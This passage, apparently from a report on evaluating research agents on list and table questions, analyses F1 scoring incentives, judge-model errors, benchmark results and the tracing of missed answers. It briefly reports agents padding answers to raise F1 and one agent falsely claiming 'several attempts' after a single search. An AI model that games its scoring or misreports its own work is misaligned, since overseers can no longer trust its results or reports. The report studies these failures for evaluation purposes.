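- F1 without the candidate = 2c / (s + g)
- Expected F1 with it = 2(c + p) / (s + g + 1)

Adding an answer raises expected F1 whenever its probability of being right, p, is greater than c / (s + g), which is half the current F1. With 8 correct answers out of 10 given and 10 in the key, F1 is 0.8 and the threshold is 40%. Adding an answer with a 50% chance of being right raises expected F1 to 0.81, and adding one with a 30% chance lowers it to 0.79. In this example, an answer with between a 40% and 50% chance of being right improves the agent's expected score even though it is more likely to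 be wrong.

Lipton and colleagues proved a general version of this result for programs that assign each item a probability and then decide which items to select. If the probabilities are accurate, the best cut-off is half the highest F1 the program can achieve. Since F1 cannot exceed 1, the best cut-off is never above 50%.

The threshold falls as the agent does worse. At an F1 of 0.2, a candidate needs only a 10% chance of being right to be worth adding. Lipton and colleagues show that a program with no information about which items qualify maximizes its expected F1 by selecting all of them. For example, an agent that knew 5 of its 100 candidates were right, but not which ones, would expect an F1 of about 0.07 from listing 10 at random and about 0.10 from listing all 100. Lipton and colleagues call this behavior undesirable. In their example of assigning subject headings to medical articles,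 a program that had lost the information it needed about rare headings would maximize its score by assigning them often.

An agent that doesn't know how a test is scored may not respond to this incentive, which matters more when developers train a model on the score. How such training affects answer length depends on the questions. In *How to Train Your Deep Research Agent?* (2026), a model trained on F1 gave answers about 18% longer than one trained on exact matches, and did worse on both measures. F1 in that paper measures word overlap in a short answer, so the result is only an analogy for lists.

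*A²Search* (2025) trained a model on questions that can have several valid answers and found the opposite effect. When F1 over the answers made up most of the reward, the model ended up giving close to one answer per question. With a lower weight on F1, it gave a moderate number. This is consistent with the threshold, because an agent that has probably found the only answer already has a high expected F1 and should add few more answers.

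### Changing the price of each error

Other scoring rules set different thresholds. Under full-match scoring, if the candidates are independent, an agent does best to include each one that is more likely right than wrong, so the threshold is 50%. Under recall alone the threshold is zero, because extra answers don't lower the score. *On the Robustness of Answer Formats in Medical Reasoning Models* (2025) describes this problem in training models to give ranked lists. The rewards favored correct answers but did not discourage needlessly long lists. The paper proposes a penalty that grows with the list's length.

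A weighted F-score lets the tester decide how much more one kind of error matters. With a weight called β (beta):

- Fβ = (1 + β²)c / (s + β²g) = (1 + β²)c / ((1 + β²)c + β²m + e)

A missed answer counts β² times as much as an extra one. With β = 2, the score is often written F2, and a missed answer counts four times as much as an extra one, which might suit the researcher who needs every vaccine trial. With β = 0.5, an extra answer counts four times as much as a missed one, which is nearer to what the cook with the allergic girlfriend needs. The threshold for adding a candidate becomes Fβ / (1 + β²). *Optimizing F-measure* (2012) confirms that a probability cut-off remains the best strategy for weighted scores.

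A simpler method is to subtract points for wrong answers. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026), a test of systems that answer questions from a set of documents, gives 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for declining to answer and −4 for a wrong one. With a penalty of k points, answering is worthwhile only if the chance of being right is at least k / (k + 1), which is 80% when k is 4. When k is 0, as in ordinary accuracy scoring, guessing never lowers the score.

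The same rule can score a list by giving one point for each correct answer and deducting k points for each extra one. Unlike the F1 threshold, the threshold for including an answer then doesn't depend on the rest of the list. The table compares the rules for an agent that has given 8 correct answers and 2 extra ones, when the answer key has 10.

| Scoring rule | Add a candidate if its chance of being right exceeds |
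|---|---|
| Recall alone | 0% |
| F2 (omissions cost four times as much) | 16% |
| F1 | 40% |
| Full match, with independent candidates | 50% |
| F0.5 (extras cost four times as much) | 64% |
| 1 point per correct answer, −4 per extra | 80% |

The last rule is severe. The agent in the table would gain 8 points and lose 8, scoring zero, the same as an empty list. This penalty makes sense if a wrong item does real damage, but using it for every purpose would favor agents that give very short lists.

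F1 can also give a model too little reason to remove unsupported claims when its coverage is low. *Learning from Unreliable Operator References* (2026) describes this problem in training customer support agents. If an agent covers 10% of the required points, doubling its precision from 50% to 100% raises F1 only from 0.17 to 0.18. The paper replaces F1 with a different reward. Before further adjustments, this reward is precision × (0.3 + 0.7 × coverage), so doubling precision doubles it at any level of coverage.

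Testers disagree about whether to tell the model the penalty for a wrong answer. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) proposes instructions that state a confidence target and a matching penalty, such as answering only when more than 90% confident and losing 9 points for a mistake. (For a 75% target the paper prints a penalty of 2, but the arithmetic gives 3.) *Why RAGs Hallucinate* doesn't tell the systems it tests how they will be scored, to measure how often they decline to answer by default.

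Either approach can be sound, but the tester should check that the instructions allow an agent to decline. Wolfson and colleagues told every model that it must always answer, even if its information was out of date. Some of the wrong answers on *MONACO* may therefore result from that instruction.

### How a judge model matches answers

All these formulas depend on c, the number of matches, which can be hard to count. An agent may write "Harvard" where the key has "Harvard University", or give a name in translation. Most testers use a language model, called a judge model, to decide whether the agent's answer matches the key.

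Gupta and colleagues give the judge the question, the key and the agent's response. The judge marks whether the response contains each answer in the key, then lists any answers in the response that the key lacks. NVIDIA's instructions for running the test, *DeepSearchQA Evaluation for AI-Q Deep Researcher*, calculate precision and recall directly from these marks and the list of extras. The key lists exactly what to look for, so the judge has an easier job than the models that had to spot missing facts in medical notes without such a list.

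The judge for *MONACO* instead starts with the response, counting the different answers in it and then listing those that match the key. *MONACO* also gives partial credit for numbers. If the key has 20 and the agent answers 16, the judge gives it a precision of 1 − 4/20, or 0.8. The instructions accept percentages within a margin of 1 to 5.5 points. Suppose again that 12 of 40 left-wing parties, or 30%, have a woman leader. An agent that missed two of the 12 would report 10 of 38, or 26%, and could still get full marks, so the tolerance for rounding can also hide omissions.

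Wong and colleagues use a judge only where simpler rules aren't enough. In the concert table, a program checks the dates, tour names and countries for exact matches, and the judge decides whether the cities and venues mean the same as those in the key. The judge also helps match the agent's column names and row labels to the key's. If it fails to recognize a row's label, every cell in that row counts both as missing from the agent's table and as extra in it.

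A single judging error also counts twice in simple lists. If an agent gives all 10 correct answers and no others, but the judge fails to recognize one, both precision and recall fall to 90%. The agent then seems to have missed one answer and invented another.

### How often judge models are wrong

The most direct evidence on judging long lists comes from Wong and colleagues. Human experts marked the cells in one response to each of 200 questions, and the verdicts of four judge models matched theirs 97.8% to 98.3% of the time. Agreement was high partly because the researchers had already revised the questions on which automatic and human scores differed too much. Even a low error rate can be too high for full-match scoring. If a judge wrongly rejected 0.2% of correct cells, with independent errors, it would fail 63% of perfect 500-cell tables.

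Gupta and colleagues do not report an error rate for their judge. Wolfson and colleagues acknowledge that their judge may accept wrong answers and reject correct ones, and they have published its decisions so that others can check them.

Studies of other tasks suggest that a judge's accuracy depends heavily on the kind of answer. Whole numbers are easy to score, and in *KCSAT-ML* (2026), a test based on exam questions, a judge agreed with fixed rules on 99.3% of 70,431 whole-number answers. Short answers from search agents are a little harder. In *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* (2026), two judges agreed with strict text matching on 96.6% and 95.9% of 1,770 outcomes. But most of the disagreements came from answers that the strict program couldn't parse, such as a line in bold type, so the judges were often more reliable than the program.

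Judges did worse on legal questions in *Beyond Case Law* (2026), where they agreed with human raters 88.3% of the time. The judge rejected an answer that the raters accepted in 10.8% of cases, and accepted one that they rejected in only 0.9%. The raters marked 72% of the model's answers correct, while the judge marked 62% correct. The judge tended to reject answers that were consistent with the answer key but less specific.

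Judges have particular trouble with valid answers that differ from the key. In *CulturalRiddles* (2026), a set of riddles from many cultures, judges rejected about 5% of plainly correct answers but 25% to 29% of valid alternatives. On a list question, the rejected alternatives would count as extra answers, which is another reason to check extras by hand. A judge that follows the key can also be wrong because the key is wrong. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) records a correct answer about Ohio's largest city that scored zero because the key still listed Cleveland.

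Changing the judge can shift scores in a consistent direction. *RUMBA* (2026), a Russian-language test of how well models remember users, had a linguist review the errors of two judges. Among the errors that affected the verdict, 64% of one judge's were too strict, while 77% of the other's were too lenient. A difference between two published scores may therefore come partly from the judges. For DeepSearchQA, Gupta and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Flash as the judge, as OpenRouter does, but NVIDIA's default is GPT-4o.

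Several judges can vote on each answer. *AJ-Bench* (2026), a test of judges that can use tools, labeled *WideSearch* answers by a majority vote of six models. Voting removes one model's occasional mistakes but not those that most of the models share.

Comparing judges is also an easy way to find the answers a person should check. In *CulturalRiddles*, human annotators disagreed with each other on 27% of the answers the judges disagreed on, about eight times the rate for answers the judges agreed on. A tester with limited time could have two judges score every list, then read the answers they scored differently and a random sample of the rest to catch errors both judges made.

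## What agents score and which error costs them more

Scores on broad research questions rose steeply between 2025 and late 2026. As far as the published figures allow a comparison, missed answers remained more common than extra ones throughout. The scores are hard to compare because some models could search and open pages, some saw only search excerpts, and some answered from memory alone.

### MONACO in 2025: answers from memory

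Wolfson and colleagues' main scores come from closed-book tests of 15 models, although they present their results as evidence about agents. They also gave documents to two of the models, but they tested no deep research agents. The main scores therefore measure how much the models knew and how well they combined that knowledge, rather than how well they searched.

OpenAI's o3 did best, with a precision of 68.1%, recall of 59.5% and F1 of 61.2%. It answered 38.7% of the questions perfectly. There is no human score for comparison because the researchers considered the questions too long to give to one person. They put their effort into checking the answer key instead.

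The two averages allow a rough estimate of which error cost o3 more:

- Missed answers per correct answer = 1 / recall − 1 = 0.68
- Extra answers per correct answer = 1 / precision − 1 = 0.47
- Share of errors that are omissions = 0.68 / (0.68 + 0.47) = 59%

Since a missed answer and an extra answer lower F1 equally, missed answers account for roughly 59% of the loss. That share is between 57% and 63% for all 15 models on the standard prompt.

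The formula is exact for a single question but only approximate for averages. Suppose an agent finds 5 of the 10 answers to one question and gives no wrong ones, then gives a wrong name for a question with a single answer. Its average precision is 50% and its average recall is 25%, so the formula attributes 75% of the loss to omissions. Applying the formula to each question and then adding up the losses gives 62.5%. *MONACO*'s partial credit for numbers and its instruction to always answer also affect the averages. It is safer to conclude that recall was lower than precision for every model.

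### Longer lists lose more answers

Wolfson and colleagues also tested two models on the 8,549 smaller list questions that make up the solutions to the long ones. They asked each model for a complete list from memory, and a program compared the words in its answers with those in the answer key. The table gives the results for OpenAI's GPT-4o, and its last column shows the result of the rough calculation above for each group.

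| Answers in the key | Number of lists | Precision | Recall | Estimated share of errors that are omissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2–5 | 4,812 | 68.9% | 61.1% | 59% |
| 6–10 | 1,312 | 72.8% | 65.6% | 58% |
| 11–20 | 1,064 | 73.1% | 61.7% | 63% |
| 21–100 | 1,206 | 80.1% | 53.5% | 78% |
| 101–500 | 137 | 79.8% | 27.6% | 91% |
| More than 500 | 18 | 80.8% | 2.5% | 99% |

Recall held up until lists reached about 20 items and then dropped sharply, while precision did not fall. The paper's text gives precision as 75–80%, but it ranges from 69% to 81% across the groups. For an answer key with 600 items, the bottom row corresponds to a list of about 19 answers, 15 of them right. A user who spot-checked that list would find about four in five entries correct and have no sign that 585 were missing.

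Meta's Llama 3-70B had lower recall than GPT-4o on every group of lists up to 100 items, but on the 18 longest lists its recall was 19.0%, compared with 2.5% for GPT-4o. GPT-4o likely stopped writing early, so its score may understate how many items it could have listed, although 18 lists are too few to be sure.

All the models also did worse on whole questions as the number of intermediate answers and source pages grew. GPT-5 and o3 scored about the same as the other models on small questions, but higher when a question needed more than 20 pages.

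An agent with search can avoid this problem by copying a long list from a page instead of producing it from memory, so the GPT-4o figures are a poor guide to a current agent's recall. They do show that precision can stay high while recall falls sharply, which is why a tester should report recall separately for short and long lists.

### DeepSearchQA in January 2026

The first *DeepSearchQA* results cover agents that searched the web. Kaggle, a Google-owned platform for data science competitions, ran the tests for Gupta and colleagues. The table shows eight of the ten systems. The "partially correct" column is 100% minus the sum of the other three classes.

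| System | F1 | Fully correct | Correct with extras | Partially correct | Fully incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Deep Research Agent | 81.9 | 66.1% | 10.3% | 13.7% | 10.0% |
| GPT-5 Pro | 79.0 | 65.2% | 8.1% | 12.6% | 14.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 76.9 | 56.6% | 9.9% | 20.8% | 12.8% |
| GPT-5 | 73.2 | 59.4% | 6.6% | 14.1% | 19.9% |
| o3 Deep Research | 66.5 | 44.2% | 11.7% | 23.9% | 20.1% |
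| o4-mini Deep Research | 61.8 | 40.4% | 7.8% | 27.7% | 24.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 43.0 | 25.9% | 5.9% | 22.9% | 45.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 40.2 | 24.0% | 4.2% | 21.2% | 50.7% |

Every "partially correct" or "fully incorrect" response missed at least one answer. Google's agent therefore missed something on 23.6% of the questions, and on another 10.3% it found everything but added something wrong. For GPT-5 Pro the figures are 26.7% and 8.1%. Omissions affected two to three times as many questions as wrong additions alone. The loss can't be split exactly between the two errors, because "partially correct" responses can contain both.

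An agent can have a low rate of "correct with extras" because it rarely finds all the answers. Claude Haiku 4.5 had the lowest rate in the paper, 1.9%, only because it found all the answers on just 14.7% of the questions. It added wrong ones on about one in eight of those. Google's agent found all the answers on 76.4% and added wrong ones on about one in seven of those, so the two were about equally prone to adding wrong answers to a complete list.

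The ranking also depends on the measure. GPT-5 got more questions entirely right than Gemini 3 Pro Preview, but had a lower F1 because it got more questions entirely wrong. A user who can only use a complete list would choose GPT-5, while one who can use a partial list would choose Gemini.

The Claude rows are hard to interpret because the table does not mark which systems could search, and Gupta and colleagues contrast deep research agents with "standalone" reasoning models. GPT-5 Pro evidently had some access to the web, because in one failure it found the Excel file it needed, said it couldn't open it, and stopped. Claude Opus 4.5's score of 40.2 looks more like the result of a test without search, or with a poor search tool, than a measure of what the model could do as an agent. Comparing that score with the ones above it, or with later Claude scores, is not safe until someone establishes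 what tools the model had.

The same doubt applies to Gupta and colleagues' conclusion, based on the low score of Gemini 2.5 Flash, that moving to a cheaper model causes a sudden collapse in research ability rather than a gradual decline. If Flash had weaker tools than the leaders, its score is less informative about the model. Later results on tables, described below, also count against such a general rule.

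### DeepSearchQA from June 2026

When developers release a new model, they usually publish a system card, a document that describes how they tested it. In the June 2026 card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic reports these *DeepSearchQA* scores for three of its models. The fifth column again comes from subtraction.

| Model | F1 | Fully correct | Correct with extras | Partially correct | Fully incorrect |
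|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 94.2 | 87.0% | 3.8% | 6.0% | 3.2% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 94.4 | 86.9% | 4.7% | 5.3% | 3.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 93.1 | 84.8% | 4.3% | 7.0% | 3.9% |

Anthropic gave the models web search, a tool for opening pages and the ability to call these tools from code. It set reasoning effort to the maximum and allowed a million tokens (words or parts of words) per question. Because these conditions were generous and Anthropic ran the tests itself, part of the gain over January may come from the setup.

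The January conclusion that the most advanced models struggle to balance precision and recall no longer holds on this test. Mythos 5 got 87.0% of the questions entirely right, about the same share as Google's January agent did with eight samples per question. The gap between F1 and the fully correct rate, which Gupta and colleagues call the last mile problem, shrank from about 16 points to 7.

Both errors became rarer. Mythos 5 missed at least one answer on 9.2% of the questions, compared with 23.6% for the January leader. When it found every answer, it added a wrong one about once in 24 questions, compared with about once in seven for the January leader. Mythos 5 was still more than twice as likely to miss an answer as to find them all and add a wrong one.

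Mythos 5 lost 5.8 points of F1, more than half of them on questions where it got nothing right. These fully incorrect responses made up 3.2% of the total and each scored zero, so they account for 3.2 points. The other 2.6 points were spread over the 9.8% of questions with partly right answers, which still had an average F1 of about 0.73. The proportions were almost the same for Google's agent in January. A developer trying to raise the score further might gain more from studying the complete failures than from looking for stray items at the ends of lists.

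The Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026. Hugging Face's *Kimi K3* page lists its F1 score as 95.0, compared with 94.2 for Claude Fable 5, the general-release version of Mythos 5. Anthropic puts the margin of error on its own figures at about 1.3 points either way, so the 0.8-point lead does not establish that Kimi K3 is better.

Scores this high are also hard to interpret because of the faults that Sharifymoghaddam and colleagues found in published answer keys. If even 2% or 3% of the original keys are wrong, a large part of the remaining loss comes from the test rather than the models. Memory also affects the scores. Without search, GPT-6.1 Sol got 70.4% of the audited questions entirely right, which is more than Google's agent scored on the full test in January.

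Anthropic's later system cards give less detail. The *System Card* for Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) shows *DeepSearchQA* results only as a chart, but it gives scores on the single-answer test BrowseComp: 90.8% for Opus 5, 90.4% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, 87.4% for Fable 5 and 84.3% for Opus 4.8. The Kimi K3 page reports 91.2% for that model. Opus 5 reached 93.6% when teams of agents worked in parallel.

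By September, Anthropic no longer reported either test. The search tests in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are Humanity's Last Exam, which consists of hard academic questions, and DRACO, which grades long reports. Neither measures whether a list is complete. OpenAI has replaced GPT-5.6 Sol with a stronger model, described in *GPT-6 Astra*. The mid-2026 scores are therefore best read as a minimum for current models on *DeepSearchQA*, though they already left little room for improvement.

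Newer models can score better on lists without inventing less. Anthropic says Opus 5 makes up facts slightly more often than Opus 4.8, although it is more accurate overall. On factual questions without search, Mythos 5.1 declines to answer less often than Mythos 5 and gives more right answers and more wrong ones. An agent that falls back on its memory when a search fails could likewise add invented items to a list.

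### Tables are still rarely complete

Agents score much lower on *WideSearch* when a whole table must be right than when each cell is scored separately. In the first tests, in 2025, o3 working alone got about 4.5% of the tables entirely right, according to OpenRouter's summary of the paper by Wong and colleagues. People working alone got about 20% entirely right. The leading single agents had an item F1, which scores each cell separately, of about 52% to 58%. The paper's best success rate differs between the preprint and the version for ICLR, a machine learning conference, so anyone quoting it should say which version they used.

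The task was even harder when agents had to solve a puzzle to identify the table's subject. On *DeepWideSearch*, Lan and colleagues found that the most advanced agents of 2025 had an average success rate of only 2.39%, though some failures came from picking the wrong subject.

OpenRouter ran newer models on *WideSearch* in August 2026. Unlike normal agents, the models saw only search excerpts and could not open pages or run code. The table gives each model's result with Perplexity's search engine and a limit of 25 turns.

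| Model | Item F1 | Complete tables | Cost per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 84.0% | 21.0% | $0.83 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 83.4% | 22.0% | $0.17 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 77.1% | 20.0% | $0.10 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 68.2% | 20.2% | $2.14 |

GPT-5.6 Sol completed more than four times the share of its tables that o3 had, with weaker tools. The 2025 finding that agents fall far short of a person working alone no longer holds on this measure. The comparison is approximate because Sol's figure comes from 100 of the 200 questions and has a margin of error of about 8 points. On all 200 questions, with a different search engine, Sol completed 16.5% of its tables. OpenRouter warns that models may have memorized some of the questions, which are public. Sol took an average of 2.3 minutes per question, compared with 2.33 hours for people.

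Cheaper models' scores did not collapse either. GPT-5.6 Luna matched Sol at a fifth of the cost, and DeepSeek V4 Flash came within 7 points of Sol's item F1 at about an eighth. Some models may still show the sudden drop that Gupta and colleagues saw below a certain level of ability, but a low price no longer reliably predicts it.

Sol had an item F1 of 84%, and a fifth of its tables were perfect. If its errors were independent, almost no table would be perfect, but they cluster in the other four-fifths. Those tables have an average item F1 of about 80%, so a user who receives one should expect about a fifth of its contents to be missing or wrong.

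The same subtraction gives about 60% for Opus 5, which completed nearly as many tables as Sol but did much worse on the rest. It may have cut its lists short or produced more tables in the wrong format, which score zero. The published totals do not show which. A tester comparing the two models on success rate alone would see almost no difference.

Models newer than those of 2025 thus still score high F1 but produce few complete tables, although results on *DeepSearchQA* might suggest otherwise. Much of the difference between the tests comes from the size of *WideSearch* tables, which often have hundreds of cells.

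In a table, it is also harder to tell which error lowers the score more, because a wrong cell counts as both missed and extra. In *Ko-WideSearch*, Jeong found that agents could usually identify the right set of items but failed to get whole rows right. Official lists make the members of those sets relatively easy to find, so most of the difficulty is in the details. In OpenRouter's run on the Fresno clinics, by contrast, nearly all the loss came from clinics the agent had left out. Testers should therefore count absent rows, blank cells and wrong cells separately, because F1 alone does not show whether an agent never found an item or found it and got a detail wrong.

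## Tracing why answers were missed

A low recall score shows that an agent missed answers, but not where it lost them. An agent that never searched for Portugal's parties needs a different fix from one that read the full list but copied only half of it. A tester can usually tell these cases apart by tracing individual missed items through the agent's trajectory.

### Finding the last trace of an item

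The tester should first check that the agent really missed the item, because a difference in formatting can look like an omission. In *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested six agents built on models with downloadable weights. For three of them, 18% to 20% of the wrong answers closely resembled the right one as text. They estimate that stripping out formatting marks and ignoring capital letters would recover roughly that share of the wrong answers.

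If the agent really did miss the item, the tester searches the trajectory for every name the item might have and notes the last place it appears, because the agent lost it just after that point.

| Last trace of the item | What went wrong | What to look for |
|---|---|---|
| In the agent's notes or a draft list | The agent found the item and dropped it | A stated reason for rejecting it, or a later list without it |
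| In the text of a page or excerpt | The agent received the evidence but did not use it | Notes on that page that pass over the item |
| Only as an address: a page containing the item is in the search results | The agent did not open the page or could not read it | No attempt to open it, an error message, or text that stops before the item |
| None | The search failed | What the same search engine returns for other queries |

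To spot the third case, the tester has to know which pages contain the item. This is easy if the answer key records the supporting pages, as *MONACO*'s does.

When there is no trace, the tester can put new queries to the same search engine, preferably soon after the run, before the results change. If a sensible query that doesn't name the item brings up the page, the agent missed it because of its queries. If the page comes up only when the query includes the item's name, the agent would have had to know the answer already, so it needed another way to find it, such as an official list. If even the name doesn't bring up the page, the search engine either lacks the page or ranks it too low, and no reasonable query would have helped.

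Take the made-up example in which an agent missed 15 of Europe's 40 left-wing parties. Tracing them might give this result:

- 7 parties belong to two countries that the agent never searched for.
- 4 are on pages that appeared in the results but that the agent didn't open.
- 2 are near the end of a long page that the software cut short.
- 1 is in the text of a page the agent opened but not in its notes.
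- 1 is in the notes but not in the final list.

The first seven omissions all come from the incomplete list of countries, so completing that list would recover more parties than any other fix. On a list question, the tester should therefore group missed items by their earliest common cause before counting causes.

The counts also show how many parties remain after each stage. Of the 40 parties, 33 are on pages in the search results, 29 on pages the agent opened, 27 in text it received, 26 in its notes and 25 in its answer. *AtlasNav* (2026) formalizes a similar measure, the share of the required evidence still available at each of four checkpoints: the evidence exists in the collection, a document containing it appears in what the agent sees, the agent opens the document, and the decisive passage enters the model's context (the text the model can see when it chooses its next action).

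Tracing a missed answer depends on a complete record of the run. In *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?*, Pagadala, Rao and Ganguly recommend logging the queries, the ranked results, the version of each page opened, the exact passages that entered the context, the reason the run ended and the final answer. The exact passages matter because the software often shortens pages. In their tests it cut every page to 6,000 characters, so a log that recorded only "page opened" could make an agent seem to have ignored text it never received.

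Even a complete log doesn't show what the model took from a passage, so testers need a rule for deciding when an agent has used evidence. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) counts evidence as used if it appears in the model's reasoning or final answer within the next three rounds. By that measure, agents often failed to use evidence that supported the answer and kept searching from their own guesses instead. Three rounds is too short for list questions, because an agent may read a party's name early on and not write it down until the final list, so the tester should check the rest of the trajectory.

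### Tool faults and task errors

Yu and colleagues sorted what goes wrong along the way into two levels. System-level errors are faults in using tools or getting access to pages, and they come in ten types:

- **Tool calls:** the agent writes a call that the software can't parse, or names a tool that doesn't exist.
- **Searches:** the agent leaves out a required field, uses a search tool for a job that needs another tool, submits its own thoughts or instructions as a query, picks the wrong specialized source, or fills the query with stray symbols.
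- **Opening pages:** the content is in a form the agent can't read, such as video, the page no longer exists, or the site blocks automated visitors.

Task-level errors are poor decisions an agent makes while its tools work properly. Yu and colleagues list five for agents that search for specific facts and three more for agents that write reports.

The study tested two models, GPT-5-mini and the open MiroThinker-30B, on 403 questions from four existing tests: 100 from BrowseComp, 100 from its Chinese counterpart, 103 from GAIA (a test of general assistants) and 100 from XBench-DS (a Chinese test of deep search). A program extracted each tool call and the reasoning behind it, and GPT-5 classified the errors. Most of these questions have a single short answer, so the results describe failures to find one fact rather than missing items from a list.

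The counts of system-level errors cover only MiroThinker-30B. Of its 19,574 steps, 7,242 (37%) contained such an error. The most common error, with 2,597 cases, was using the wrong tool for the job. In one example, the agent wrote "Open the page" but sent the page's address to the search engine. Unreadable tool calls were rare, with 46 cases. On the two BrowseComp tests, sites that blocked the agent accounted for a third of the faulty steps.

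However, a fault in the trajectory may be unrelated to the missed answer. On GAIA, 72% of the steps had a system-level error, the highest rate of the four tests, yet the agent got 63% of the questions right. On BrowseComp, only 25% of the steps had such an error, and the agent got 17% right. Agents often recover by trying again or finding another page. When a tester finds a blocked page, the next step is to check whether the agent got the same information elsewhere.

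The table adds up the task-level errors over the four tests.

| Task-level error | What the agent does | MiroThinker-30B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ineffective query | Keeps sending vague or nearly identical queries | 79 | 67 |
| Observation neglect | Receives useful evidence but doesn't use it | 50 | 6 |
| Surface-level skimming | Relies on excerpts without opening the pages | 34 | 38 |
| Rabbit hole trap | Spends many steps on pages of little relevance | 26 | 5 |
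| Premature stopping | Answers before it has collected enough evidence | 18 | 174 |

MiroThinker-30B searched persistently but wrote poor queries and overlooked evidence it had received, while 60% of GPT-5-mini's errors came from stopping too soon. A larger search budget would therefore do little for GPT-5-mini, which rarely used the budget it already had.

These frequencies are rougher than they look in the table. The judge saw the correct answer, and its instructions define success partly as retrieving everything that answer requires. This may explain much of the close match between error-free runs and correct answers, which Yu and colleagues cite as support for their categories. The published instructions also omit observation neglect and skimming, so readers can't tell how the judge assigned those labels. For MiroThinker-30B, the counts on the two BrowseComp tests add up to 106 and 96,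 although each test had 100 questions.

An error label doesn't always mean a wrong answer, either. On XBench-DS, GPT-5-mini answered 41% of the questions correctly, but the judge found only 19% of its runs free of error. At least 22 correct answers therefore came from runs with an error label. Some may have been lucky guesses or answers from memory. For others, the judge may have expected more searching than the question needed.

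### Why agents leave gaps in tables

Wong and colleagues studied failures on the kind of question where omissions matter most. Every system they tested had lower recall than precision. Working alone, Gemini 2.5 Pro filled cells with 63% precision but only 48% recall. They read agents' reasoning to find out why, and they illustrate each failure pattern they found with a Gemini 2.5 Pro run, but they don't say how often each pattern occurred.

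In one run, the agent had to list the top five universities in each of five subject areas, with their overall rankings, websites, application deadlines and fees. It wrote a good query for each subject's ranking but none for the deadlines or fees. Wong and colleagues call this incomplete query decomposition. A tester can check for it before tracing any single cell by listing each part of the question and marking which queries in the trajectory cover it.

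Another agent gave up after one bad search. Asked for the yearly growth of every sub-Saharan African economy, it sent a broad query and opened a World Bank page with figures only for the whole region. It then reported that it could not find the figures by country "after several attempts". It had not taken the obvious next step of searching for each country separately. The log contains only one query, so the final message would have misled a tester who read only the answer.

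A third agent looked for the minimum grades that Harvard requires for a master's in civil engineering and found a requirement of 3.0 out of 4.0 on a University of Houston page. The agent used evidence, but for the wrong university. To catch this error, the tester has to compare the page's address with the row where the agent entered the figure.

Some agents failed in more basic ways. They sent invalid tool calls, produced broken tables, ran out of context, or declined to answer because the table would be too long. One such failure can lose every answer in a table, so a tester should set these runs aside before tracing individual items.

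Two other results suggest that most of the missing cells could have been found. People consulted 44 web pages per table on average, while Gemini 2.5 Pro ran 7.5 searches and opened 1.6 pages, and OpenAI's o3 ran 13.3 searches and opened 5.8. Wong and colleagues also ran the model Kimi K2 up to 128 times on each question. Item F1 was close to 80% when they counted only the best run for each question, against 54% for a typical run. The tools and the web hadn't improved between runs, so a typical run must have been able to find much of what it missed.

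### Changing the search engine

A trajectory shows where an item disappeared, but to learn what would have prevented that, a tester has to change something and run the agent again. These repeat runs need fixed documents instead of the live web, so *BrowseComp-Plus* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) pairs 830 BrowseComp questions with a collection of 100,195 documents. Fourteen students spent more than 400 hours checking that the documents supported the answers. Each question has about six documents with needed evidence, about three of which contain the answer, and about 76 misleading documents.

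Each agent then took the test with two search engines. BM25, a long-established method, ranks documents by the words they share with the query. Qwen3-Embedding-8B uses a neural network to match documents to the query by meaning. Each search returned the first 512 tokens of five documents.

| Model | Correct with BM25 | Correct with Qwen3-Embedding-8B |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 55.9% | 70.1% |
| o3 | 49.3% | 63.5% |
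| GPT-4.1 | 14.6% | 35.4% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 15.5% | 36.1% |

Only the search engine changed, so it accounts for GPT-5's gain of 14 points. The agent retrieved 79% of the needed documents instead of 62%, with slightly fewer searches. A tester who saw only the BM25 result could easily have blamed the model for failures that a better search engine would have prevented.

The agent's queries matter at least as much. When Chen, Ma and colleagues submitted each full question as a single query, the top five results from the better engine contained 14.5% of the needed documents. GPT-5 retrieved 79% of them over about 22 searches. Liu and colleagues used the same engine for all six of their agents, and the share of answer-bearing documents retrieved still ranged from 52% to 79%. They attribute the difference to the agents' queries.

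To test how many errors would remain with perfect search, Chen, Ma and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 all the needed documents. It answered 93.5% of the questions correctly. Human annotators confirmed that the documents were sufficient to answer the other 6.5%, so the model missed those because of reasoning errors. The smaller Qwen3-32B answered 83% correctly when given the documents, compared with 10% when it had to search for them itself.

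Opening full documents also improved accuracy. For about 13.5% of the questions, none of the answer-bearing documents had the answer in its first 512 tokens, so an agent that saw only these excerpts could not have found the answer in them. When GPT-4.1 gained a tool for opening full documents, its accuracy rose from 35% to 44%, although it opened fewer than two per question.

### Putting the evidence in front of the agent

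A page in the search results doesn't help if the agent never opens it. Pagadala and colleagues tested this with two fairly small models, Qwen3.5-35B and Nemotron-3-Nano-30B, on about 25 *BrowseComp-Plus* questions that each model had got wrong from memory. In half of the runs, the conversation contained the model's earlier wrong answer.

One condition put a page containing the answer at the top of the first search results. The agents opened a decisive source in only 36% to 46% of these runs. Accuracy rose by 22 percentage points for Qwen3.5 and by 10 for Nemotron, but Nemotron's gain was too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

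In another condition, the model had the decisive passages in its context before it began searching. Comparison runs began with a passage that didn't settle the question. The decisive passages raised accuracy by 51 percentage points for Qwen3.5, which answered correctly in 44 of 50 runs, and by 22 points for Nemotron, which answered correctly in only 21 of 51.

Much of Nemotron's loss in accuracy came from failing to finish, which could be mistaken for poor reasoning if only accuracy were measured. In 19 of its 51 runs with search tools, it kept searching until it reached its 20-round limit and then returned nothing, even when asked for a final answer. When it did give a readable answer, it was right in 21 of 26 cases. With the same passages and no search tools, it was right 89% of the time, which suggests it could understand them.

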